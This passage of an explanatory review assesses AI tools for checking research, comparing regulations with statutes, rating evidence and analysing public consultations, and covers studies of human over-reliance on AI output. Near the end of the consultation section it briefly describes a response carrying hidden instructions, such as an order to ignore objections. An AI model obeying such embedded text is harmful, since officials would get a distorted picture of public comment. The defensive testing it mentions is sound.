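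Much of the gap between 6 and 83 per cent comes from what each team counted as a correct flag. Son and colleagues accepted only the 91 acknowledged errors. o3's scores imply about 315 flags per run, so its precision could not have exceeded 29 per cent (91 of 315) even if every flag had been a genuine mistake. Bianchi and colleagues accepted any genuine mistake, including typos in formulas and wrong cross-references. They classed 86 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive mistakes, which might change a result or mislead a reader. By that standard, only 27 per cent of the checker's flags were useful.

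The evaluation also favoured Bianchi and colleagues' checker. They drew the 60 papers from those in which it had already flagged a substantive mistake, and the reviewers were not blind because they started from its explanations. But strict counting does not fully explain SPOT's low figure. Experts who examined the flags in a few SPOT papers found only one genuine mistake that the benchmark had not listed, a wrong unit that made a surface area 10,000 times too small, and most of the other flags were wrong.

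Newer systems find more errors. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested the tool on 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs. It found 26, while the underlying model found 16 in a single pass. The paper compares these results with SPOT's original best of 21 per cent, but that figure came from a stricter grader and covered every type of error. These included duplicated images, of which o3 found none. On equations and proofs, o3 had found 63 per cent at least once in four attempts. The improvement is probably real but smaller than the comparison suggests.

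Google's test has no precision figure, but a survey of authors at two computer-science conferences gives some idea of the tool's accuracy. More than 90 per cent of respondents called its feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 56 per cent at one conference and 65 per cent at the other thought it mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Authors can quickly discard a false comment about their own proof, but an official usually can't do the same with comments about somebody else's study.

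In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers and tested how well twelve systems found them. Three leading models given the same one-sentence instruction found 12 to 60 per cent of the astrophysics errors. The team's own system, Skepthical, found 71 per cent, partly because it always retrieves the cited papers. The coding assistant Claude Code could also have retrieved them but never did.

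For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of flags on the unaltered papers were clearly false. The rate was much higher for mathematics, where 30 per cent of the leading systems' flags were false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. AI systems made most of these judgements, and a component of Skepthical judged the mathematics flags, so Skepthical's low rate of false alarms is not fully independent evidence.

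In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Combining systems also means a lot of reading, because the eleven in Litvak's results table made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, though many presumably overlap.

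| Test | Known errors | System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 acknowledged by the papers' authors | o3 | 21% | 6% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted | GPT-5 checker | 60% | 83% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 from SPOT | Paper Assistant Tool | 90% | Not reported |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted in astrophysics papers | Skepthical | 71% | 97% not clearly false |
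| Litvak | 100 planted | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured |

Planting errors in papers lets researchers know what a system should find, but planted errors may differ from real ones, and some aren't errors at all. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid. Detection also depends on the kind of error. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system found only 27 per cent of the faults planted in the findings, results and conclusions of 115 papers, though the systems tested used smaller or openly available models.

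A tool can also do well on planted errors and badly on real papers. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that detected 67 of 68 planted faults, all fake citation commands or broken cross-references, with no false alarms. When the developers ran the full program on real papers, another AI system reviewed 379 of its findings and judged 14 per cent correct and 60 per cent false. Most of the false findings came from reference checks on PDF files, where the program had to search by title.

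When a model flags an error, the flag is easier to trust if an ordinary program can verify it. *KAPPA* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to translate proofs from statistics papers into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The system found the known error in each of the three published papers tested. The model also found these errors without Lean, and it may have seen the published corrections, so the test is weak evidence that the system can find new errors. But when a refuted step is written in Lean, anyone can recheck it without a language model, which most AI reviews don't allow.

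### Comparing regulations with statutes

Comparing two documents can expose changes that a reader would miss in either one alone. RegCheck, another tool that *Kurate* describes, compares a published paper with the study's registration, the plan that researchers file in advance. If the heater study's plan named fires as the main outcome but the article reported only unattended hours, readers should ask why. The researchers may have had a good reason, such as too few fires to analyse.

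US officials have proposed much larger reviews of legal texts. Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy set out a plan for AI-powered deregulation in November 2024. Since January 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and other agencies have sought to use language models to undo large numbers of federal rules, according to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026). One method is to give a model each regulation and the statute that authorizes it, then ask which of the regulation's requirements are not in the statute.

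Suppose a statute tells an agency to "set standards that reduce the risk of fire from portable heaters", and the agency's rule requires an automatic shut-off switch. A model asked whether the statute requires the switch could correctly answer no, because the statute never mentions one. But the legislature left the choice of standard to the agency, so the useful legal question is whether the statute permits the requirement. The answer may depend on a definition in another chapter or a court ruling that the model was not given. A list of rules "not required by statute" could therefore be entirely accurate and still include many lawful and useful rules.

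Ascher objects that the federal effort has barely any human oversight, that models are poor at resisting misguided instructions, and that courts can strike down agency actions that lack support. His main example is a ruling on humanities grants that officials cancelled with ChatGPT's help. That task involved sorting grant descriptions, not comparing legal texts. He accepts that models could help find weaknesses in draft rules if accountable officials can check the results. His article is a legal argument and cites no measurements of how accurately these tools read regulations.

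An agency could measure the model's accuracy by having lawyers classify a random sample of rules before they see the model's answers. The sample should include rules that the model did not flag, or the test will miss conflicts that the model overlooked. A state that uses the same tool on its own code would need its own test, because its statutes may use different wording to grant powers to agencies.

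### Rating the strength of evidence

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, built Policy Atlas to help policymakers find and summarise evidence on what works. At first, a language model read each document and gave it up to five stars using a written rubric. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that the ratings were inconsistent and that the model handled different types of document poorly. Users also could not tell how it had reached a score, which made scores hard to challenge.

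Nesta replaced the single judgement with a classification and a set of rules. GPT-5.2 reads the title and abstract and assigns the document to a category. Each category has a base score, from one star for expert opinion to five for a systematic review. Fixed rules then adjust the score, for example by lowering it for a causal study with a small sample. Users see the category and the model's reason for it, so they can challenge a classification they think is wrong, such as an opinion piece labelled as a trial.

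GPT-5.2 chose the right category for 69 of the 90 documents that people had labelled (76.7 per cent). Some of the 21 mistakes may be harmless, because several kinds of study share a score. But Nesta chose GPT-5.2 because it did best on those same 90 documents, so its accuracy on new ones may be a little lower. Nobody measured whether the star ratings were right. A careless systematic review still starts with five stars, and its abstract may not show that it was careless.

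For a group of similar policies, Policy Atlas takes the highest qualifying score and caps it if, for example, the evidence comes from a single study. The score describes the type of evidence available, not how well that evidence supports a particular claim. A large, well-run trial of unattended hours would deserve a high rating even though it would contain no figures on fires.

Direct ratings by a model worked better in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of research on microbes and cancer. Most of the models' ratings were within one level of the experts' consensus. This may be because the material was narrower than the mixture of trials, reports and opinion that Policy Atlas handles. The models also tended to list the same limitations, while the experts' lists differed and complemented each other, which suggests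 that a second expert would add more than a second model.

### Clean reports and lists of alleged errors

A genuine contradiction shows that at least one of two statements is wrong, or that the document leaves out something that would reconcile them. Someone still has to find out which, if either, is wrong and whether the conclusion depends on it. A clean report shows even less, since the tool may have failed to read the results or missed an omission, and invented data can be consistent. The made-up Marlow and Teague article could pass both statcheck and GRIM, because the error about fires is in the review that cites it.

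Lists of alleged errors are easy to misuse because they cost so little to make. Suppose a manufacturer that opposes the heater rule runs an error finder on ten studies the agency relies on. At the rates Bianchi and colleagues found, it would get 47 flags for less than five dollars. About 39 would be real mistakes, 13 of them substantive, and even those 13 might not affect the findings the agency uses. The manufacturer could announce "47 errors in the government's evidence" the same afternoon. Experts might need days to check the list, and by then a sound study could have lost its credibility with the public.

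*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes three models that flagged "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, including one, Gemma 3 27B, that did so in almost all. A manual check of some of these claims found that a few were wrong and others were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. If a model flags 90 per cent of sound studies, the likelihood ratio for a flag cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. Someone who was 80 per cent confident that a study was sound should still be at least 78 per cent confident after the model flags it.

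The agency can run the same tool on the studies that the manufacturer prefers, which will probably produce a similar list. It can also ask the manufacturer where each alleged error is, which calculation or passage shows it, and how it affects the conclusion. Each item should be labeled unverified in the public record until someone has checked it. Ignoring the list would still be a mistake. One flag that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed was an invalid step in a proof, and it undermined three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

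## AI analysis of what the public says

Governments sometimes receive more public comments than their staff can read. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, some of which draw more than 100,000 responses. Language models can sort that many responses in hours. But their summaries can mislead officials even when every response is real and the totals add up, so citation checks and consistency analyses offer little protection.

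### Finding themes and assigning them

Analysts usually turn free-text responses into numbers in two stages. They first list the points people make, which is called theme generation. For the heater rule, the list might include "switches cost too much" and "tenants will tape the switch down". They then record which of those points each response makes, which is called theme mapping, so the agency can report how often each came up.

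The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes how researchers analyse consultation responses by hand. They read a sample, typically 100 to 200 responses, until new responses stop adding themes, and then classify the rest. In very large consultations, they sometimes classify only some of the responses. An AI tool can process all of them, which is an advantage if most would otherwise go unread.

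Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, groups all the responses by topic to produce a draft list of themes. Policy staff edit the list, and a language model then assigns the approved themes to each response. The Department for Transport built its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute. Their tool runs a model several times on shuffled batches of responses to propose themes, then merges the proposals. Staff read a random sample of responses and add, drop or reword themes. Several model runs then vote on whether each response mentions each theme. Voting improved the tool's performance, but correlated errors between runs limit how much it can help.

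Mistakes in identifying themes carry over into mapping responses to them, because nobody can count a response under a theme that isn't on the list. The department cites an experiment in which a model mapped responses to themes it had generated itself. When researchers compared the result with human mapping to human-generated themes, the best F1 score was 0.45.

F1 is calculated from precision and recall. Suppose that, for a single response, the tool finds themes A and B, and the reviewer finds A, B and C. Both of the tool's themes are correct, so precision is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. The tool found two of the reviewer's three themes, so recall is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67.

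F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ (1 + 0.67) = 0.8

Evaluators average these scores over all responses. The calculation gives every theme the same weight. If A and B are complaints about cost that thousands of people made, and C is an engineer's point that the cited article has no data on fires, the tool still scores 0.8.

### Consult in Scotland

The Scottish Government used Consult on a consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew about 2,000 responses. Six officials divided the responses between them, checked the themes Consult had assigned, and changed any they disagreed with. They made no changes in 60 per cent of responses. Makinson and colleagues treated the amended themes as correct and calculated an average F1 of 0.76 for Consult's original assignments.

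The median review took 23 seconds. Many responses were only a sentence or two long, and reviewers spent more time on the longer ones, so the short median doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. But we can't tell from review times whether they would have chosen the same themes without seeing Consult's answer.

Consult and the human reviewers differed in how they used two extra labels. "Other" was for responses that gave a reason missing from the theme list, and "No Reason Given" was for responses with no clear reason. Consult used "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Consult used "No Reason Given" 1,086 times, while the reviewers used it 723 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded some people as giving no reason when a reviewer thought they had given one that the list didn't cover.

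An official who saw only Consult's output would have had little reason to suspect that the list was incomplete. Not all of the 793 labels represent missed arguments, though. Reviewers told Makinson and colleagues that they also used "Other" to mark negative responses, and sometimes because they had overlooked a theme already on the list. Looking back, they thought that Consult's first, longer list had contained most of the missing themes. Shortening and editing that list had probably removed them, so Consult's main failure was that it did not detect the gap afterwards.

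The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a later test of the tool on a consultation about disability benefits and employment support. Reviewers could choose "None of the above" when no listed theme fit a response, but Consult could not. Reviewers chose it for 4.5 per cent of the 70,738 responses in the main phase, or about 3,200. The Incubator concludes that the list missed no common theme. This seems right, but the list could still have missed many uncommon ones, because 3,200 responses could contain hundreds of different arguments.

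### Comparing the tool with disagreement between people

People disagree about themes too, so a tool cannot be expected to score 1. A fairer standard is how well two human reviewers agree.

| Consultation | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, between reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

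The Independent Water Commission reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales in 2025. Its test of Consult involved two groups of experts, so the tool has two scores. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time.

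These percentages are not comparable, because Consult had two chances to match and each human group had one. If a third human group had agreed with each of the others 55 per cent of the time, and agreement means choosing exactly the same themes, it could have matched at least one of them in up to 77.5 per cent of cases. Most of the difference between 55 and 83 could therefore come from the way the government counted. The F1 scores avoid this problem and show a smaller advantage for the tool.

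The disability benefits test has a different problem. Two reviewers independently checked Consult's mapping of the same 17,000 responses. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, one reviewer adds C and the other adds D. Each reviewer has an F1 of 0.8 with Consult, but they share only two of their three themes, so their F1 with each other is 0.67. Consult scores higher because both reviewers started from its mapping.

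If both reviewers had made the same corrections, they would have agreed with each other more than with Consult. The scores suggest that their corrections often differed, either because Consult made few obvious mistakes or because the themes were open to interpretation. Policy experts gave further feedback on the themes before the main phase, in which Consult scored 0.82. That feedback may have raised the score by making the themes clearer. The Incubator for AI infers that Consult maps themes at least as well as people do, but it would need reviewers who had not seen Consult's answers to establish that.

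### Blind and non-blind results

The Department for Transport ran a blind evaluation, in which people analysed the responses without seeing the tool's work. It also ran a non-blind evaluation, in which staff reviewed and amended the tool's output on live consultations.

| Task and measure | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Theme generation, recall | 75% (11 questions) | 90% (32 questions) |
| Theme mapping, F1 | 0.75 (11 questions) | 0.93 (7 questions) |

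The tool helped to write the answers that the department marked it against, so the non-blind figure for mapping is not an independent test. Any mistake that a reviewer leaves in place counts as a correct answer. Suppose a tool assigns 100 themes, of which 75 are right, and misses 25 others. Its true F1 is 0.75. If reviewers remove only 7 of the 25 wrong themes and add only 7 of the 25 missing ones, the tool will score 0.93. A much better tool with reviewers who caught every mistake could get the same score, so the department could not tell from the score alone which of the two it had.

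Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen, probably explains part of the gap. Coding by the department's own researchers, done without AI, hints at this. On one question, two of them separately coded a sample of 50 responses and agreed at 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On two other questions, one researcher did all the coding and the other reviewed a tenth of it, and agreement rose to 0.99, apparently on the same measure. People therefore seem to accept a colleague's finished work readily as well.

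But the whole gap can't be attributed to anchoring, because the blind and non-blind mapping tests used different questions, and some questions are easier than others. The blind set came from a call for ideas on transport strategy and from surveys of paid online participants. The non-blind set came from a consultation on booking driving tests and a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine. The Department for Transport had also upgraded the tool by the time of the driving-test consultation. In the live tests, the tool had generated most of the themes, and it may apply these more easily than themes written by people.

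The human answers also varied in quality. The tool's average F1 was 0.82 on the three blind questions that departmental researchers had analysed and 0.72 on the other eight, which crowd workers had labelled. A low score can therefore reflect mistakes in the human answers. The department could measure anchoring properly by giving half its reviewers the tool's answers and the other half a blank form for the same responses.

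Theme generation is also hard to verify. In the blind test, the tool found 124 of the 165 human themes, but only half of its themes matched a human one. Another language model decided which themes matched, and it agreed imperfectly with human judgements (F1 of 0.8). The unmatched themes could be real points that people had missed, points they thought too minor to list, or inventions, and the department didn't distinguish between these. Reviewers of the live consultations kept 91 per cent of the tool's main themes. They may have recognised good themes they would not have thought of, or been reluctant to delete plausible ones.

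The department also reports that the tool agreed with people on 93 per cent of individual decisions in the blind test. As with abstract screening, this figure overstates the tool's performance, because most themes are absent from most responses and a tool that assigned none would still usually be right. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71 in the same test.

Measured by kappa, the tool generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other (0.56 compared with 0.52 overall). But almost all of that comparison involved crowd workers. On the one question that two departmental researchers coded separately, the kappa was 0.77 between the researchers and 0.60 between the tool and the human coding. This is weak evidence because the sample was only 50 responses, but it is the evaluation's closest comparison between the tool and the staff it would replace.

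### Whether staff need to check the mapping

The department requires staff to review the themes but treats a formal review of the mapping as optional, partly because of the mapping scores. Another reason is that people choose whether to respond, so "47 per cent of respondents" does not describe public opinion and a small error in it matters little. In its guidance, the department prefers phrases such as "a dominant view" to such figures. It would rather spend limited staff time on the theme list, where one omission affects every response, and on reading letters to find quotations for the final report. It also gives each percentage a confidence interval to show that it is an estimate.

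The argument about self-selection is sound. The Independent Water Commission (2025), for example, received 50,114 responses to its consultation, and 48,345 of them (96 per cent) came through four campaigns. So the number of people who raised a point partly reflects how many supporters a campaign group could email.

The department calculates the confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tool's own results, so they measure how much a percentage would vary with a different set of respondents but don't cover classification errors. In the blind test, mapping recall was 0.90 and precision 0.71, which implies that the tool assigned roughly 27 per cent more themes than people did (0.90 ÷ 0.71 = 1.27). If the excess were even across themes, a theme that people found in 20 per cent of 10,000 responses would appear in the results as about 25 per cent, with an interval of less than one point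 on either side, and a reader would reasonably but wrongly rule out 20 per cent.

Mapping errors can also affect which responses people read. An official looking for quotations on fire safety will probably open the responses filed under fire safety and miss any relevant ones that the tool filed elsewhere. Occasional checks are therefore worthwhile even if nobody publishes the percentages. Having someone code 100 random responses per question without seeing the tool's answers would take hours rather than weeks, and would give the department an error rate for that consultation.

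Members of the public seem to want such checks. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) describes 18 small-group discussions of Consult with 144 people who broadly reflected the UK population. When asked to choose up to three safeguards, 85 per cent picked human oversight. Participants thought the share of responses that people check should depend on the topic. While 67 per cent agreed that Consult would benefit consultations, only 45 per cent thought its benefits outweighed its risks, and 29 per cent thought the opposite.

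More than three-quarters remained concerned about manipulation of the model after hearing how the developers planned to address it. Someone could attempt this by submitting a response containing hidden instructions, such as an order to ignore objections. The Department for Transport was still testing its tool against such attacks when it published its evaluation. A mapping check might reveal a successful attack if the sample included the affected responses.

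Average scores can also hide a group whose writing the tool misreads. The department compared mapping accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, and found no consistent disadvantage for any group. However, the participants came from an online research platform and included only seven people with no formal qualifications and eleven aged 70 or over. The test also included few people who struggle with written English, who are the most obvious concern.

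### Rare but decisive arguments

Consult's evaluators stress that theme rankings barely change when people correct the mapping. In the disability benefits test, themes moved by half a place on average. Rankings were less stable in Scotland, where at least one theme moved four or more places on four of the six questions. On the question Makinson and colleagues used as an illustration, Consult's most common theme had 318 mentions and its second most common had 277. After correction, the first had 250 and the second 329, so without the correction a report would have misidentified the most common view.

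Even a perfect ranking can leave out the most important response. Suppose 5,000 people write to the agency about the heater rule, and one of them is the engineer who noticed that the 40 per cent figure isn't about fires. Her argument could change the decision because it removes the main evidence for the rule, but "Switches cost too much" will rank first whether or not the tool records her point. A consultation isn't a vote, and in the United States agencies have a legal duty to consider relevant material however few people submit it.

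The tests are weakest on this kind of response. The Incubator excluded themes found in under 5 per cent of responses from its ranking comparison, because small changes in a rare theme's count can move it many places. This is reasonable when comparing rankings, but the result applies only to common themes. The Department for Transport's guidance on how many responses to read also focuses on common themes. In its example, a reviewer reads 120 of 5,000 responses to be about 95 per cent sure of seeing every theme that appears in at least 5 per cent of the 5,000. A single response, such as the engineer's letter, has a 2.4 per cent chance of being among the 120.

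The department's tool searches separately for rare arguments. It lists "golden insights", points that only a few people may have made but that could matter for policy. Staff review the list, and the tool then finds the responses that express each point. In the live consultations, the final lists contained 749 golden insights, and the department reports recall of 90 per cent.

That figure is hard to interpret, because the department scored golden insights separately only in the non-blind evaluation. The tool's measured recall falls when a reviewer adds an insight it missed. But a reviewer who reads 120 of 5,000 letters is unlikely to find a rare argument that the tool overlooked, so most such omissions would not lower its measured recall. The net zero ports consultation partly avoids this problem because staff read every response, an average of 34 per question. They added no missing insights.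 It is unknown whether the tool works as well on 25,000 responses.

A better test would be for the agency to write ten responses that each contain one important and unusual argument, mix them into a copy of the real responses, run the tool, and count how many of the ten reach the list of golden insights. It could phrase some of them badly or bury the argument in a complaint about something else. It could also use them to check whether staff later merge a specific objection into a vague heading.

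Human analysis can also miss the engineer's letter. If an agency pays people to read only a tenth of the responses, her letter has a 90 per cent chance of going unread, whereas an AI tool would at least process it. The Water Commission used Consult to analyse answers to its questionnaire, while policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. This protects unusual arguments made by organisations, but a private citizen who reported a serious flaw through the web form would depend more on the tool.

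Outsiders could look for missing arguments if they had the original responses. In *Independent Water Commission* (Hardy, 2025), an environment minister told Parliament that it was up to the commission whether to publish its submissions. Publication can raise privacy problems, but respondents could still check the analysis of their own letters if the agency told them which themes the tool had assigned.

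The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says Consult is being tested on a few live consultations, with a wider release planned for 2027. Planted letters and blind checks would be easiest to add before that release.

### Group statements written by AI

In small-group deliberation, people discuss an issue and try to reach a shared position, so an AI tool can shape what they say as well as summarise it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the best-known experiment in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by exchanging reasons under fair conditions.

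Each member of a small group first writes a private opinion on a question. A language model drafts several group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows the group the top-ranked draft. Members then criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the research. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and views within groups moved closer together after the process. The team found similar effects in an online citizens' assembly, a group selected to resemble the wider population.

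A preference of 56 per cent is modestly above the 50 per cent expected if people had no preference. It measures how much participants liked a statement, which is appropriate for a mediator, but not whether the statement is true. The system doesn't check facts, so if four of five members of a group believe that shut-off switches cut fires by 40 per cent, a statement that repeats the figure may well win the most approval. The fifth member can object in her criticism, but the revised statement still has to please the others.

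It is also unclear what the agreement means, because members of these groups wrote to the system rather than talking to one another, and could converge on a statement without having heard the reasons behind each other's views. In a face-to-face assembly, a person who doubts the 40 per cent figure could ask where it came from and watch the others try to answer. An AI-written statement might save time at the end of such a discussion but would be a poor substitute for it.

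An assembly that uses such a system can keep the two tasks separate. Someone should check the factual claims in a draft statement before members vote on it, and the published version should include the draft, the criticisms and any minority position. Officials can then see what the group agreed on and which facts it assumed.

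## Experiments on how people check and use AI output

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a person noticing that an AI output is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this, usually by showing paid online participants a mix of right and wrong outputs. They call accepting a wrong output over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this research and distinguishes scepticism (suspecting that an answer needs checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Someone can suspect an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error. Nearly every study in the review measured reliance, and few measured scepticism directly.

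### Full text, passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 Americans to check answers that an AI system had extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers made about 30 per cent of the answers wrong by telling a model to write plausible errors. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

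| Measure | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published averages, assuming exactly 30 per cent of answers were wrong. People judge correctly when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, so the share judged correctly minus the share accepted equals wrong answers caught minus wrong answers missed. For the explanation group, that is 80.8 − 86.5 = −5.7 points. Wrong answers caught and missed total 30 points, so this group caught about 12 and missed about 18.

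The explanation group caught far fewer errors than the full-article group, a difference of 1.2 standard deviations, although the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. A reader who looked only at overall accuracy could therefore miss the drawback of using explanations to save time. Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment. People with explanations would judge 95 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 90 per cent for people with the article, but they would miss 30 errors instead of 13.

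The researchers' instructions probably made the explanations more misleading than necessary. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not, but they asked the model to justify the answer. Participants therefore had reason to mistake a one-sided argument for a check, although the model sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. Participants also couldn't open the article, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an explanation comes with its source.

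The explanation group trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. But its trust in the AI that had written the answers was higher, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 for the full-article group. Asking officials whether they trust an AI check could therefore miss its main effect, which is on their trust in the document it checked.

Explanations did the most harm on answers that combined several facts, such as a study's main finding. The three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts, such as where the study took place. Most claims in a policy review are closer to the first kind. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, an earlier study by Si, Goyal and colleagues, compared AI explanations with a search engine among 80 online workers. It found that the explanations helped workers verify claims, except when the explanations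 were convincingly wrong.

### Evidence in the same window

Explanations seem to do less harm when the evidence is available alongside them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that participants could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the rest saw only a sentence restating the verdict and score. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

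Participants used 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. Neither type of explanation made a significant difference to these rates, but with about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Explanations did make participants less likely to open all the evidence. Without one, 83 per cent did so, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw an explanation of uncertainty and 57 per cent of those who saw an explanation of the verdict.

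The 36 per cent may be lower than it would be in an office, because participants could choose "do more research" without having to do any, while an official who chose it would have to spend time on it. In early trials without the five-minute limit, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers added the limit and changed the question to direct attention back to the system. Some people apparently saw little need for the AI's verdict when they had the documents and time to read them.

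Warren and colleagues left out the sources' names so that familiar ones would not sway participants. Participants complained about this and looked for other clues, and some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. The 40 per cent figure in the heater review could reassure a reader in the same way.

### Why links and explanations work differently

Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and source links on the same kind of question. Explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. People shown source links accepted wrong answers less often. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a link makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to judge.

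A simple rule shows how the two could pull in opposite directions. A busy person checks a claim if:

perceived chance of error × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose an official thinks a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and an error would take her an hour to correct. Checking is then worth up to six minutes of her time. She will skip the check if finding the right page takes 15 minutes, but she will do it if a link opens the page and she can read it in three. If a fluent explanation lowers her estimate of the chance of error to 4 per cent without changing the true chance, checking seems worth only 2.4 minutes and she will not open the link.

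A link makes checking easier only for people who follow it. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, participants followed source links only 10 to 28 per cent of the time. In one of those studies, the researchers had chosen links to accurate, high-quality pages, and Warren and colleagues suspect that the credibility of the sources explained more of the benefit than their contents did. An AI-written review may link to a respectable journal article that doesn't support its claim, and readers who don't click may then become more confident in an error.

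In interviews with users of AVA, the World Bank tool, Karnatak and colleagues also found that users treated its suggestions as substantive policy recommendations because they rested on World Bank reports and came in a compact, citable form. A recommendation can have both features without following from the cited page. Placing the relevant passage next to the claim may be safer than linking to it, since 64 per cent of participants opened every document when the evidence was in the same window. However, the tasks differed too much to attribute the whole difference to the layout.

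### Warnings and forced delays

General warnings are easy to give, but the evidence that they work is weak. In a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) tried to discredit AI as a source before people read its misinformation. Participants' general trust in AI fell, but the specific false claims influenced them as much as before. Blanchard and colleagues take both results as signs that awareness of AI's faults does not reliably change behaviour.

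Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three measures on 400 people who answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images with AI advice. The measures were a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left users to work out the final answer. All three reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice. Some participants became more confident after misjudging when to rely on the AI.

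Suppose an official receives 100 AI-checked claims, of which 80 are true, and accepts 90 per cent of both the true and the false ones. A stern warning reduces both rates to 70 per cent. She then accepts 14 false claims instead of 18, which would count as less over-reliance in a study. But she accepts only 56 true claims instead of 72, and she is no better at telling true claims from false ones. Whether the warning helped depends on how much harm comes from rejecting a true claim compared with accepting a false one.

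More specific warnings look more promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people where an AI system tended to fail, and this helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. For the heater review, a note could say that the tool often reports one outcome as another, so readers should check that each figure about fires counts fires. An agency can write such a note only if it has tested the tool and recorded its mistakes.

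Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can rely on the AI. The software may ask for the user's own answer first, or delay showing the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such measures can reduce over-reliance in decisions about nutrition. Blanchard and colleagues do not report the effect of a delay by itself, and a delay seems unlikely to help someone who has nothing to examine in the meantime. Asking for the user's answer first also records what they thought before seeing the AI's answer. The Department for Transport had no such record in its non-blind tests, which produced much higher scores than its blind ones.

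### One-sided summaries in search results

People who accept a summary may also change their view of the policy it concerns. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested preregistered hypotheses in an experiment with 2,004 US adults. Participants looked at a mock page of 12 search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. For four-fifths of participants, the page also had a 100-word AI summary of those results, at the top or in the middle. The researchers had instructed the model to stress only benefits or only harms.

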